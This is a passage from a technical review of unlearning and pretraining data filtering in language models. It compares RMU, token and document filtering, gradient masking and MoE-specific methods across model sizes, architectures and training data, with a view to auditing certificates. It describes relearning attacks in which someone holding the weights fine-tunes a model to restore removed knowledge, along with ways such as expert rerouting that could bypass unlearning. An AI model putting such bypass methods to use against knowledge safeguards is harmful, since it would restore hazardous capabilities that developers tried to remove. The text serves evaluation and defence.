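Rathi and Radford measured how easily an attacker with the weights can restore knowledge removed from a model. They trained transformers from scratch on educational web text at six sizes from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using more text for the larger models. They aimed to remove medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous subjects that models of this size know too little about to test.

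One series of models was trained without a filter, and a second was trained without the documents that a classifier marked as medical. The other two series filtered individual tokens. With loss masking, the model can read a medical token as context but never trains to predict it. Token removal does the same and also replaces the token in the text with a blank placeholder. For comparison, Rathi and Radford applied RMU, an unlearning method.

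For the attack, they fine-tuned each model on medical research articles and counted the tokens it needed before its loss on such text matched that of the unfiltered model of the same size. They tried several learning rates for each model and kept the one that needed the fewest steps, which brings the count closer to what a competent attacker would need. As a share of the computing used in pretraining, the computing needed for the attack fell with model size for every method, and it fell fastest for RMU. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing RMU took one-thirteenth as many tokens as undoing token removal, a third as many as undoing loss masking and two-thirds as many as undoing document filtering. The gap is therefore modest for document filtering, which is the kind of filtering that O'Brien and colleagues used.

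Part of this trend comes from the choice of denominator. Larger models take more pretraining, so even a constant number of relearning tokens would be a shrinking share of it. This doesn't affect comparisons between methods at the same size or the finding that RMU's curve is steeper than the others.

In the comparison that Rathi and Radford report, the RMU model had a loss of 10.7 on medical text before the fine-tuning attack. This was three times the loss of the model trained with token removal, and close to the 11.5 that a uniform guess over a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens would give. An auditor who measured only residual knowledge would have ranked RMU first, but its loss dropped steeply within a couple of fine-tuning steps, while the loss of the filtered models fell more gradually.

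It is less certain how much of RMU's decline is due to size, because Rathi and Radford used the same RMU settings throughout. They set the scale c to 20 at every size, regardless of the activations' norm. They always altered three layers, the middle one and the two before it, which made up 43% of the smallest model's 7 layers but only 9% of the largest model's 32. They tuned the attack for each model but not the defence, so a developer who retuned RMU at each size might see a less steep decline. The experiment is still realistic for an auditor, because a careless reading of a certificate would allow a developer to reuse a fixed recipe on a larger model.

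Data filtering, by contrast, became more effective with size by another measure, which Rathi and Radford call compute slowdown. They take a filtered model's loss on medical text, find how much computing an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss, and compare the two budgets. Suppose that loss falls with computing C as A·C^(−p) for unfiltered models and as B·C^(−q) for filtered ones. Setting the two losses equal gives

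$$\text{slowdown} = \left(\frac{B}{A}\right)^{1/p} C^{\,1-q/p}$$

If filtering makes the medical loss improve more slowly, so that q is smaller than p, the slowdown grows as compute increases. Rathi and Radford found that the slowdown did grow. At 1.8 billion parameters, it was about 30-fold for document filtering and more than 7,000-fold for token removal.

The 7,000-fold slowdown is less certain than the 30-fold one because it appears to depend on extending the fitted line below 61 million parameters, the smallest size in the experiment. Training compute grows with the square of model size when the amount of text grows in proportion to size, so the range from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters spans a factor of about 890 in compute. A 7,000-fold slowdown corresponds to an unfiltered model of about 22 million parameters, which is below that range. The 30-fold slowdown corresponds to about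 330 million parameters, which is well inside it.

The exponent 1/p also magnifies small differences. If p were 0.1, a loss 40% higher than that of an unfiltered model would mean about a 30-fold slowdown. The direction of the trend is therefore more reliable than its size. The trend was measured only through loss, because the smaller models knew too little medicine for exam questions to be informative. At 1.8 billion parameters, though, the filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams.

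In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) also found that size helped a method that acts during pretraining without discarding data. Their method, selective gradient masking, reserves a few components in every layer for the target subject. Text labelled as belonging to that subject updates only the reserved weights. The developer switches those weights off when training on text they are confident is harmless, and unlabelled text updates all the weights. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero, which ideally removes the model's knowledge of the subject.

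Target text that the labels miss can also update the rest of the network, which is the method's weak point. Shilov and colleagues measured this leakage on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target. In one run the labels missed 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens. After the reserved weights were removed, the model's loss on Spanish equalled that of an ordinary model trained on all the English and only 965,000 tokens of Spanish. Leakage is the second token count divided by the first, here about 0.7%. For plain data filtering it is 100% by definition, because every missed token trains the model normally.

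Leakage fell steadily as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, even though the number of reserved components stayed fixed and their share of the model shrank. At 64 million parameters, leakage was between 0.5% and 2% even when the labels missed up to 40% of the Spanish text. The denominator again makes these percentages hard to interpret. Larger models had more training text and therefore more missed Spanish, so a constant absolute leak would also appear as a falling percentage. This matters because Shilov and colleagues cite research on data poisoning in which the number of bad samples needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow.

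The relearning test covered only one model size, a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia from which biology had been removed. The attacker needed 13 million tokens of biology text to undo RMU and 92 million to undo gradient masking. A model trained without the biology articles needed 85 million, and one trained without neighbouring subjects as well needed 92 million. The original training data contained about 137 million tokens of biology, so undoing the masking took about two-thirds of that amount and undoing RMU about a tenth.

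Document filtering therefore beat RMU by a factor of 6.5 in this experiment, but by a factor of only 1.5 in Rathi and Radford's experiment, which used a model seven times larger. If the trend they found held across laboratories, the gap should be wider at the larger size. The subject, the filter, the RMU settings and the attacker's mixture of data evidently matter more than a sevenfold difference in size, so an auditor can't combine ratios from separate studies into one scaling curve.

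### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Parameters | Source of the knowledge | Removal method | Effect of greater size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Di Gennaro and colleagues | 0.5 to 7 billion | Fine-tuning | SimNPO; a method with a stopping condition | Similar forget scores, higher utility |
| Kwon and colleagues | 7 and 13 billion | Fine-tuning | NPO and four others | More removed details still given; more retained knowledge kept, with four of the five methods |
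| Krishnan and colleagues | 20 to 210 million | Training from scratch on invented biographies | Gradient ascent; SimNPO | Answers suppressed, more biographies kept |
| Rathi and Radford | 61 million to 1.8 billion | Pretraining | RMU; document and token filtering | Cheaper relearning, most of all for RMU; larger compute slowdown from filtering |
| Shilov and colleagues | 8 to 64 million | Pretraining | Selective gradient masking | Smaller share of missed text leaks |

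Most of the disagreement disappears when the measures are considered separately. A larger model can score the same as a smaller one on direct questions while keeping more of the underlying text and relearning faster. Rathi and Radford's RMU models, for example, predicted medical text very poorly but recovered quickly. The one real conflict is between Di Gennaro and colleagues and Kwon and colleagues, who both removed facts about invented people and asked direct questions. Their designs differ in the score, the stopping rule, the use of images and the range of model sizes, which overlap only at 7 billion parameters. It isn't clear from the data which of these differences is responsible.

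The source of the knowledge matters too. A network may store facts learned in a short round of fine-tuning differently from facts repeated many times in pretraining. The most reassuring result, the flat curve on TOFU, comes from fine-tuned facts, the kind of test that Deeb and Roger distrust. It would be unwise to extend it to knowledge of virology, which a model learns from thousands of documents throughout pretraining.

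Kwon and colleagues propose that size matters, where it does, because of redundancy. A larger model stores the same fact in more places, so training that disrupts one copy leaves others. This is plausible, but they did not measure redundancy, and their results would look much the same if the larger model had only needed more training.

Another possibility is that unlearning affects a larger model more narrowly. A model with spare capacity can change its response to the forget-set examples without disturbing much else. That would explain why general abilities survive better. In Kwon and colleagues' experiment, for example, NPO lowered the smaller model's score on a general test of image understanding by 2.6 points and the larger model's by 0.3. Narrower unlearning would also explain why the biographies survive, since the network's responses to them are separate from its responses to the forget-set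 examples. The rise in utility, which looks like a benefit, would then have the same cause as the growing gap between tests.

The evidence for this is indirect. Kwon and colleagues tested new pictures and new wordings. On questions that name the person, the extra leakage on this unfamiliar material was larger at 13 billion parameters for four of the five methods. The increase was at most five points, and there was no consistent pattern on questions that don't name the person.

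Larger models also relearn faster for a reason that has little to do with unlearning. They generally learn more from each token, so they would pick up a subject faster even if they had never been trained on it. The filtered models of Rathi and Radford became relatively easier to attack as they grew too, although their filters became more effective. A pass mark such as "resists 10,000 steps of further training" therefore depends on the model size at which the auditor set it. Comparing the unlearned model with a filtered one of the same size avoids this problem.

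### Beyond 13 billion parameters

None of these studies altered the weights of a model larger than 13 billion parameters. Meta's Llama 3.1, an open model from 2024, has 405 billion, about 30 times as many. Llama 3.1 is also more than 200 times the size of the largest model in Rathi and Radford's relearning experiments and more than 6,000 times the size of the largest in the leakage experiment. Shilov and colleagues call their results a proof of concept because their models were much smaller than current ones, and add that their architecture was simpler than the mixture-of-experts designs now common.

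The main obstacle to these experiments is hardware. Suriyakumar, Sekhari and Wilson (2025), in *UCD*, had up to eight Nvidia H200 GPUs with 141 gigabytes of memory each. They ran the usual baselines on a 13-billion-parameter model, and believed they were the first to do so on any model larger than Llama 2 7B. At 70 billion parameters, NPO ran out of memory.

Conventional full-precision training stores four 32-bit numbers for every weight: the weight, its gradient and two running averages that the optimiser needs. For 70 billion weights that comes to about 1,120 gigabytes, and the eight processors have 1,128 in total. NPO also needs the original model's probabilities, which usually means keeping a second copy of the model in memory. Lower precision reduces the total, and so does LoRA, a technique that freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. The ceiling on model size is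 due more to academic budgets than to any property of unlearning, and a developer seeking a certificate for a large model would presumably have the machines to test it.

Suriyakumar and colleagues applied unlearning to Llama 2 70B without changing its weights. Their method uses two small models, one fine-tuned on the forget set and one on the retain set. As the large model generates text, the method subtracts the difference between the small models' log-probabilities from the large model's own, which lowers the chance of any word that is more probable under the forget-set model than under the retain-set model. On TOFU this came close to a retrained model in forgetting and raised utility from about 45% to 62%. The method may suit a company that offers its model only through an interface. Anyone who holds the weights can run the large model without the small ones, so the result doesn't show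 how much training it would take to relearn the forget set.

A developer who cannot test a larger model directly could extrapolate from a curve fitted to smaller ones, but this works only if the curve keeps its shape. Di Gennaro and colleagues point out that, before unlearning, scores on the original TOFU questions were already close to the maximum of 1 at 7 billion parameters. Their exponent of 0.269 would almost double that score by 70 billion parameters, which is impossible, so the power law must stop holding before then.

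The second requirement is that the slope be accurate, and four sizes can't establish that. For paraphrased questions after unlearning with their own method, Di Gennaro and colleagues report a slope of −0.041 and an R² of 0.357, so the line explains 36% of the variation between sizes. By the usual regression formula, a 95% interval for the slope runs from about −0.21 to 0.13. Between 7 and 405 billion parameters, the score would fall by more than half at the lower end of that interval and rise by two-thirds at the upper end. The low R² is not a fault in itself, since a flat line never explains much variation. But the absence of a visible trend over a 14-fold range of sizes is not enough to show that there would be no trend over the next 58-fold.

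Extrapolation also assumes that the rest of the pipeline still works at larger sizes. Rathi and Radford labelled their data with the help of models far more capable than the ones they were training, and they note that such models become harder to find as the trained model approaches the frontier. Retraining a comparison model is also so expensive at large sizes that the models that matter most lack the natural reference for measuring how much training they need to relearn what was removed.

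Finally, Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, with filtering improving with size only up to a point. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few samples the filter misses, or from a handful of examples that a search tool places in its prompt. They call for experiments beyond 7 billion parameters to test this. A curve fitted to models of 1.8 billion parameters and below would not show such a reversal.

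## Comparisons across architectures and model families

A pipeline's settings are the easiest part to copy to another model family, but also the most likely to be wrong there. A new family usually differs in network depth and width, training text and sometimes basic design, and a setting tuned on the old model may depend on any of these. The scale c in RMU is the best-understood example of such a setting.

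### Why an RMU scale fails on another model

RMU trains the activation h on forget-set text towards the vector c·u. Since u has length 1, the target has length c, and the forget loss for one text is

$$\lVert h - c\,u\rVert^2 = \lVert h\rVert^2 + c^2 - 2c\,\lVert h\rVert\cos\theta$$

where θ is the angle between h and u. If h starts shorter than c, training can lower the loss by lengthening h in the direction of u, and the meaningless part then drowns out the original content. If h starts much longer than c, the first term dominates, and it falls only if h shrinks. With a length of 20 and c = 6.5, turning h all the way to the direction of u without shortening it would still leave a loss of 13.5², or about 182.

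Dang and colleagues applied RMU to Zephyr-7B at each layer from the 3rd to the 31st, keeping the target activation length c at 6.5. Up to layer 10, the activations started shorter than 6.5 and grew towards that length, and unlearning worked. From layer 11 on, they started longer than 6.5 and stayed that long throughout training, and unlearning largely failed. This is probably because each layer adds its output to a running total, so to shrink the total, the three layers that RMU updates would have to cancel what all the earlier layers had contributed.

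Raising c lowered accuracy on MMLU as well as on the weapons questions, so a very large c doesn't solve the problem. When Dang and colleagues added a fixed amount of noise to the activations of Zephyr-7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral-7B, the output of deeper layers changed less than that of early ones, by amounts that differed between models. A value of c that works is therefore specific to both the layer and the model.

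Adaptive RMU replaces c with β‖h₀(x)‖, where h₀(x) is the original model's activation on the same text. With β = 5, the target is five times as long as the activation it replaces, on any model and at any layer. The developer can compute these lengths once and store them, so the method needs no more compute than RMU. The developer still has to tune β and the layer. Dang and colleagues tried β at 2, 3, 5 and 10, and reported results for β = 5 on three more models. Each cell below gives accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, where guessing scores 25%, followed by accuracy on MMLU.

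| Layer | Yi-6B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.8 / 60.0 | 71.2 / 62.0 | 67.3 / 58.7 |
| 3 | 65.0 / 60.1 | 46.4 / 60.7 | 28.0 / 54.5 |
| 5 | 35.2 / 59.4 | 28.2 / 59.7 | 27.6 / 54.9 |
| 7 | 26.1 / 56.5 | 29.3 / 60.0 | 26.3 / 55.7 |
| 8 | 63.3 / 59.9 | 33.7 / 60.1 | 24.5 / 47.3 |
| 10 | 27.1 / 53.7 | 65.1 / 61.8 | 26.1 / 47.4 |
| 11 | 27.4 / 48.1 | 64.9 / 61.3 | 27.6 / 35.1 |

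All three models have 32 layers, so a layer number means the same relative depth in each. Layer 7 works on all of them, as it does on Zephyr-7B. This is fairly good evidence that an RMU recipe can move between dense models (those that use all their weights for every token) of similar size. Results at nearby layers are less consistent. At layer 10, the same recipe removes the knowledge from Yi-6B but leaves most of it in Llama 3 8B, and at layer 11 it lowers Mistral-7B's MMLU score by 24 points. Yi-6B fails at layer 8 but not at layers 7 and 9, which looks more like an accident of training than a property of the model.

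The effect of unlearning depends on the subject being removed, even when the model stays the same. Dang and colleagues used almost the same settings on Zephyr-7B to remove economics, law and physics. At layer 7, accuracy on these subjects fell to between 24% and 27%, but accuracy on the rest of MMLU also fell, from 58.9% to 39.4%.

### The spread of published settings

Published scales for RMU differ by far more than activation lengths could explain. *REVS* (Ashuach, Tutek and Belinkov, 2024) used RMU as a baseline for removing memorised social security numbers and email addresses. On Llama 3 8B, the search selected a scale of 1 for the social security numbers and 1,000 for the email addresses. On GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, it selected 1,000 for the social security numbers and 0.161 for the email addresses. All four runs steered layer 7.

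Within each pair the model and the layer are the same, so something other than activation length must explain the gap. Ashuach and colleagues adapted RMU to act on a single token and chose the settings with the highest combined score for removal and preservation. RMU averaged below 18 out of 100 on all four tests, while their own method averaged between 62 and 90. When every setting does badly, the best one may have scored highest mostly by chance, and its value is then of little use to anyone else.

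A poor hyperparameter search can also make a good method look weak. In *Learning What to Forget*, Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026) found that RMU did much better on TOFU than an earlier comparison had reported, once they had tuned it as carefully as the other methods. They selected layer 4 and a scale of 4.39.

Yüce and colleagues tuned each method in two stages because a full search on an 8-billion-parameter model would have taken too much compute. They first ran 50 trials per method on Llama 3.2 1B, varying all the settings. They then carried the best configuration over to Llama 3.1 8B and retuned only the learning rate, in five trials. They therefore applied RMU at layer 4 in both models, although that layer is a quarter of the way through the small model and an eighth of the way through the large one. The learning rate they chose for RMU on the large model was 4.5 times the one for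 the small model.

The ranking of methods changed between the two models. Yüce and colleagues rated each method by the percentage fall in the model's score on the removed authors, counting its most revealing answer over several paraphrases, minus the percentage fall on the retained authors. With 10% of the authors to remove, NPO scored 54.6 and SimNPO 33.9 on the small model, while NPO scored 43.0 and SimNPO 62.8 on the large model. An auditor who had compared the two methods only on the small model would have chosen the lower-scoring one for the large model.

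NPO's learning rate was the same in both stages, so it ran with identical settings on both models. It removed less from the larger model (a fall of 48.0% against 56.0% on the removed authors) and did more damage (a fall of 5.0% against 1.4% on the retained ones). This agrees with Kwon and colleagues' finding that a fixed recipe leaves more behind in a larger model. But each figure comes from a single run, and the comparison mixes how well a method suits the larger model with how well its small-model settings carry over. A full search for settings at 8 billion parameters might have changed the order of the methods again.

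Settings tuned for one deletion size can fail at another. Yüce and colleagues tuned JensUn, a method that replaces the usual losses with a bounded measure of distance between probability distributions, for removing 10% of the authors, and it did well in that case. With the same settings and 5% of the authors to remove, the 1-billion-parameter model lost everything about the removed authors, but its score on the retained authors also fell by 97.3%. When the task was to remove 1% of the authors from the 8-billion-parameter model, the score on the removed authors fell by only 5.0%.

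### Certifying the settings or the search

An outside auditor can rerun fixed settings exactly, but the evidence above suggests that these settings often fail on a different model. Yüce and colleagues conclude that a fair ranking of unlearning methods requires retuning each one for the target case, and the same reasoning favours certifying the search rather than the settings. The certificate would then have to fix the range of each setting, the number of trials and the score used to choose the best settings. It should also require a wider search when a chosen value lies at the edge of its range. For RMU, Yüce and colleagues' search chose layer 4, the lowest layer allowed, and a learning rate on the large model close to the upper limit, so better settings may lie outside those ranges.

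The score used to select a model is probably the weakest part of the search. One full evaluation cost about $180 in fees for the language model that graded the answers, so Yüce and colleagues tuned with a cheaper score that measures how much of the original answer a model reproduces word for word. On this score, FUNDIAL, a competing method, came very close to their own (0.712 against 0.717), but the full evaluation gave FUNDIAL 35.4 and their method 78.1. A search that relies on the cheaper score can therefore choose a model that fails the full evaluation.

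Yüce and colleagues also overrode their search once, on a second benchmark. They rejected the top trial for one method because its model had forgotten too little, and used the runner-up instead. This was sensible, but a certified procedure would have to specify in advance when a person may override the search. So the certificate can cover the search, but each model the search produces still has to pass the full evaluation.

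### Mixture-of-experts models

Retuning helps only if the method suits the new model. In each layer of a mixture-of-experts model, a router scores the experts for every token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. DeepSeek-V2-Lite, for example, uses 6 of 64. The other experts don't process that token and aren't trained on it.

In *SEUF*, Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) applied gradient ascent, gradient difference (gradient ascent plus ordinary training on the retain set), NPO and RMU to two mixture-of-experts models and two dense ones. They used the WMDP data and tuned each combination of method and model. The mixture-of-experts models mostly lost far more general ability than the dense ones. In *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026) later ran three of these methods on one of the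 same mixture-of-experts models and on the chat version of the other. The table gives MMLU accuracy after unlearning, in per cent.

| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE, Zhuang and colleagues | Qwen1.5-MoE, Xie and colleagues | DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Zhuang and colleagues | DeepSeek-V2-Lite-Chat, Xie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8 | 59.5 | 55.5 | 56.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 33.9 | 32.2 | 31.5 | 33.1 |
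| Gradient difference | 29.7 | 23.0 | 39.3 | 37.2 |
| NPO | 46.1 | 24.8 | 47.0 | 24.7 |
| RMU | 35.6 | not tested | 45.4 | not tested |
| SEUF (with gradient ascent in the 2024 runs) | 50.1 | 49.2 | 51.0 | 45.5 |
| TRACE | not tested | 58.2 | not tested | 55.4 |

Several of these models scored close to 25% on MMLU, the score expected from guessing, so they had lost nearly all the knowledge that the test measures. Their low scores on the weapons questions are therefore poor evidence that unlearning removed knowledge of that subject in particular.

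Zhuang and colleagues traced the damage to the routers. Before unlearning, between 6 and 9 of the 64 experts in a layer handled most of the forget-set tokens. During gradient ascent, the routers gradually sent these tokens to other experts as the forget loss fell. Training therefore damaged experts that had little to do with weapons but were needed for other subjects, while unlearning affected the original experts less and less.

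Freezing the routers did not help. Routing depends on the output of earlier layers, which unlearning changes. Gradient ascent on Qwen1.5-MoE left MMLU accuracy at 33.9% when it updated both routers and experts, 32.4% when it updated only the experts, and 29.8% when it updated only the routers.

If the original experts keep the knowledge, as Zhuang and colleagues believe, someone with the weights might recover it by redirecting tokens to those experts, with little or no further training. The shift in routing makes this plausible but does not prove it. Researchers could test it directly by forcing the unlearned model to use the same experts as the original model and asking the questions again.

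Zhuang and colleagues' remedy, SEUF, finds the expert with the highest router scores on the forget set and trains only that expert and its router, about 0.06% of the weights. A penalty keeps the router choosing the same expert. On Qwen1.5-MoE, combining SEUF with gradient ascent left accuracy on the weapons questions about the same as gradient ascent alone and raised MMLU from 33.9% to 50.1%. On DeepSeek-V2-Lite, at the same level of forgetting, MMLU was 51.0% after unlearning one expert and 28.5% after unlearning three in different layers.

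Zhuang and colleagues also attacked a SEUF model with optimised prompts, and its accuracy on the removed facts stayed at 1%. This attack doesn't change the weights, and SEUF leaves 99.94% of them unchanged, so an auditor would also want to know how much retraining the model would need to relearn the facts.

Xie and colleagues argue that one expert is too few, because forget-set text activates several of them strongly. They also identify a second problem. The gradient for one expert under gradient difference is

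$$\nabla = -\,p_f\, g_f + \lambda\, p_r\, g_r$$

where p_f and p_r are the shares of forget-set and retain-set tokens that the router sends to this expert, g_f and g_r are the average gradients from those tokens, and λ is the retain weight. Suppose that an expert handles 40% of the forget-set tokens and 4% of the retain-set tokens. The retain set then protects it only a tenth as strongly as it would if the two shares were equal. Raising λ for the whole model would over-protect the experts that already see plenty of retain-set text.

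TRACE, their method, trains only the experts with unusually high p_f and gives extra weight to the retain-set tokens that pass through them. Most of the improvement in MMLU came from the choice of experts. On Qwen1.5-MoE, MMLU was 23.0% after gradient difference on all the weights, 57.3% after gradient difference on the chosen experts alone, and 58.2% with the extra weighting. This doesn't necessarily contradict Zhuang and colleagues' result that training one expert is best, since they used gradient ascent, which in its usual form has no retain term. The right number of experts to train may therefore depend on the loss, so a pipeline would have to specify both.

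The retain set may also have to change with the architecture. On Zephyr-7B, Adaptive RMU worked better with Wikitext as the retain set, as Li and colleagues' method had. When Dang and colleagues instead used text on neighbouring topics in biology and computer security, unlearning had almost no effect at most layers, and at the two layers where it worked, MMLU accuracy fell to about 30%.

On the mixture-of-experts models, Xie and colleagues found that text on neighbouring subjects passes through more of the same experts as the forget set. Plain gradient difference with this text as the retain set did about as well as TRACE with Wikitext. Because the unlearning methods differ as well as the architectures, routing may not be the whole reason. Still, a retain set that an auditor approved for a dense model could be wrong for a mixture-of-experts model.

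Not every mixture-of-experts model collapses. When Zhuang and colleagues removed facts about public figures instead of weapons knowledge, gradient ascent lowered DeepSeek-V2-Lite's MMLU score by only 3.5 points, though it lowered Qwen1.5-MoE's by 11. Xie and colleagues tried to remove the text of the Harry Potter books from Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 3 billion of its roughly 30 billion parameters for each token. The standard method, NPO, left the score on retained questions unchanged at about 62.5 but removed too little of the target text, lowering the score on the forgotten content only from 45.8 to 34.1.

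No two models in these experiments differ only in whether they use a mixture of experts. Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite also differ from the dense models in developer, training text and size. The two research groups obtained different results for NPO on the same Qwen model, 46.1% and 24.8%, perhaps because they stopped at different points in the trade-off between forgetting and utility. The change in routing during unlearning is better evidence that the architecture matters, because a dense model has no router.

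### Vision-language models

*What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced IDUnlearn-Bench, a test of whether models that accept images can forget a person. The researchers applied seven unlearning methods to six models from three families: Qwen3-VL with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters, the two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 that Kwon and colleagues also compared, and Llama 3.2 Vision with 11 billion. They invented 60 people, each with 24 images and a set of written records, and fine-tuned every model on 10,050 questions about them. They then removed one or five of these people and asked new questions.

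Some questions give the person's name, face or fingerprint and ask for a detail, while others give a detail or a document and ask for the person. A third group asks whether two pieces of evidence belong to the same person. The hardest group, reconstruction, requires the model to combine clues, such as a relationship and an attribute.

Sun and colleagues report that forgetting varied substantially between models and tasks. Differences between the three families could have several causes, because the families process images differently, use different language models and had different general training. The models may also have memorised the invented people to different degrees before unlearning. The three Qwen3-VL models share a design, so they are the better test, but even their results don't follow a simple trend.

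The table shows results from Sun and colleagues, who used MMUN-Lang to unlearn five people. MMUN-Lang updates only the language weights most relevant to the forget set. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers before and after unlearning.

| Questions | Qwen3-VL 2B | Qwen3-VL 4B | Qwen3-VL 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details of removed people | 98.57 → 40.00 | 98.57 → 44.76 | 98.57 → 14.29 |
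| Reconstruction, removed people | 77.78 → 46.67 | 71.11 → 75.56 | 71.11 → 33.33 |
| Details of retained people | 100.00 → 79.48 | 100.00 → 93.68 | 100.00 → 64.03 |
| Reconstruction, retained people | 74.95 → 63.23 | 71.92 → 66.26 | 73.94 → 69.90 |

After unlearning, the middle-sized model, with 4 billion parameters, answered three-quarters of the reconstruction questions about removed people, slightly more than before. Interpolating between the smallest and largest models would have predicted between a third and a half. The percentages fit a set of 90 questions, so the rise amounts to four answers and may be noise. The middle model also answered 26 and 38 more questions than the other two, and these gaps are much less likely to be noise, even though all the questions concern the same five people.

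The method may have acted less strongly on the 4-billion-parameter model, which also kept the most details about the retained people. Update strength can't be the full explanation, because removal on the 8-billion-parameter model was selective: reconstruction fell by 38 points for the removed people and by only 4 for the retained ones.

The best version of the method also changed with model size. On the 2-billion-parameter model, updating only the vision weights left the fewest details of the removed people, while on the 8-billion-parameter model updating only the language weights did. A pipeline that fixed this choice after tests on the smaller model would have used the worse of these two versions on the larger one.

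A check can also reveal a change in one model but not in another. On the 2-billion model, MMUN-Lang raised the share of matching pairs that the model recognised as the same person from 42.5% to 92.5% for the removed people and from 34.1% to 73.6% for the retained people. The correct answer to all these questions is yes, so the model may only have become more likely to answer yes. On the 4-billion model, the score for the removed people was already 100% before unlearning, so the test could not have shown such a shift.

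### Reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and facts that unlearning has removed from the answer can still appear in those steps. Wang and colleagues proposed the method R2MU in 2025 to address this problem. Multiple-choice tests such as WMDP score only the chosen option, so a model could pass while writing the removed fact in its reasoning. The tests used on ordinary models therefore cover only part of a reasoning model's output, unless the auditor also grades the reasoning.

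Evidence from ordinary models may carry over badly to reasoning models for other reasons too. Developers train reasoning models to take the kind of steps that can recover a removed fact from the remaining ones. RMU may also disrupt a model less when it processes its own reasoning than when it processes forget-set text, because the two differ in style. Both are plausible extrapolations, and experiments would have to establish how much they matter.

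An unlearning method built for one kind of model can fail on another. R2MU steers the activations associated with written reasoning, and Sun and colleagues tested it on vision-language models that had learned about invented people from short questions and answers, not from worked reasoning. On the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model, it cut correct answers about the details of removed people from 98.57% to 12.38%, close to the 10.48% that the model scored before it had learned about them. But it also cut the score for the retained people from 100% to 9.09%, so it had removed nearly everything the model learned in fine-tuning. Because of how these models were trained, the result doesn't show that R2MU would do the same to a reasoning model.

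Reasoning models offer a cleaner comparison than the other changes of architecture, because many of them are ordinary models that the developer has trained further. A researcher could apply one pipeline to the model before and after this training and grade the answers and the reasoning separately. The architecture would be the same, so any difference would come from the extra training. If the developer unlearns first and trains the model to reason afterwards, the long further training may bring forgotten content back.

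## Experiments on changes in training data

When a model's size and architecture stay the same, a new training corpus may still repeat the target knowledge more often, tie it to more of the model's other knowledge, or contain it in forms that the old filter and forget set miss. The developer may also continue training the model after unlearning. Any of these changes can affect the result of unlearning, even if every pipeline setting stays the same.

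### How often the target appears

Krishnan and colleagues studied fact frequency on OLMo-7B because anyone can search its pretraining corpus, Dolma. For each fact, they counted how often its subject and answer, such as a country and its capital, occur within 200 tokens of each other. They then sorted the facts into rare, medium and common groups.

| Facts | Median count, rare group | Median count, common group | Ratio |
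|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals of countries | 4,897 | 1,749,344 | 357 |
| Questions from Wikipedia (the ZSRE benchmark) | 226 | 185,913 | 823 |
| Authors of books | 124 | 21,362 | 172 |

They unlearned either the rare or the common facts with gradient ascent, SimNPO or refusal training, and used the group in between as the retain set. One test asked the questions in new wording. Another showed the model a question with its correct answer and compared the probabilities of "True" and "False". For the same loss of utility, the rare facts disappeared faster and more completely. Even when the model no longer gave the common facts in answer to reworded questions, its true-or-false score on them stayed at 99% or above. Because every answer shown was correct, a model biased towards "True" would also score well on that test, but the score for the rare facts did fall.

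The groups differ in more than frequency, since Paris is linked to far more of what a model knows than the capital of Kiribati is. The same researchers' experiment with invented biographies gives cleaner evidence. Repeating some of the biographies ten times as often left biography completion about 20 points higher after unlearning. Neither experiment gives a count above which unlearning fails. The median "common" book appears 21,362 times, within the range of the "rare" capitals.

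Frequency also rises with the size of the corpus. If the target's share of the text stays the same, it appears ten times as often in a corpus ten times as large. A move to a larger model often brings more training text and therefore a higher frequency, which experiments that train every model size on the same data don't capture. A developer with a searchable corpus could easily supply the counts for each model.

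The OLMo experiment also casts doubt on the common practice of using MMLU to check for damage from unlearning. Unlearning made the model noticeably worse at answering unrelated questions in its own words, but its score on a short version of MMLU did not drop. Good settings were harder to find than for the tiny models, and during the search the model collapsed more often than it forgot effectively.

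Unlearning results also depend on whether the model learned the target in pretraining or in fine-tuning. In *PULSE* (2025), a benchmark for models that handle images and text, unlearning fine-tuned knowledge reduced the model's general ability by at most about 10%, while unlearning pretrained knowledge reduced it by over 90%. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) also found that such models forget pretrained knowledge more slowly, although the gap shrinks in the average over eight methods because some methods forget nothing or badly damage the model.

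That paper gives a simple reason for the difference. If the model learned the target in fine-tuning, the model as it was before fine-tuning is a perfect solution, because it lacks the target and has lost nothing else. No such model exists for pretrained knowledge, and the paper proves, under certain assumptions, that removing it always causes some loss of other knowledge. This is another reason to distrust tests on fine-tuned facts, as Deeb and Roger do.

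### How the target connects to other knowledge

Shah, Hu and Le (2026), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, asked whether facts with many connections leak more after unlearning. They used two subjects, the Harry Potter books and the US senators of 2000 to 2010, and four models: OPT-2.7B, Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 8B. For each subject they drew a graph that links people, places and events mentioned together in the books or in Wikipedia. They then gave every question an entanglement score:

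$$\text{score}(x) = \sum_{n} \text{freq}(n) \times 0.85^{\,\text{hops}(n)}$$

The sum runs over the entities that question x names, freq(n) is how often the question names entity n, and hops(n) is the number of links between n and the nearest of a few central figures. A question that names one central character and one entity two links away scores 1 + 0.85², or about 1.72. The score therefore depends directly on a question's wording and only indirectly on the fact it asks about.

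Shah and colleagues compared two unlearning methods. "Who's Harry Potter" (WHP; Eldan and Russinovich, 2023) trains the model to replace specific continuations with generic ones. GA+KL combines gradient ascent on the forget set with a penalty for changing the model's outputs on the retain set. Before unlearning, the models answered high-scoring questions correctly more often, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. After WHP, the correlations weakened to between 0.16 and 0.33. After GA+KL, they were negative for both subjects and all four models, at −0.14 to −0.25.

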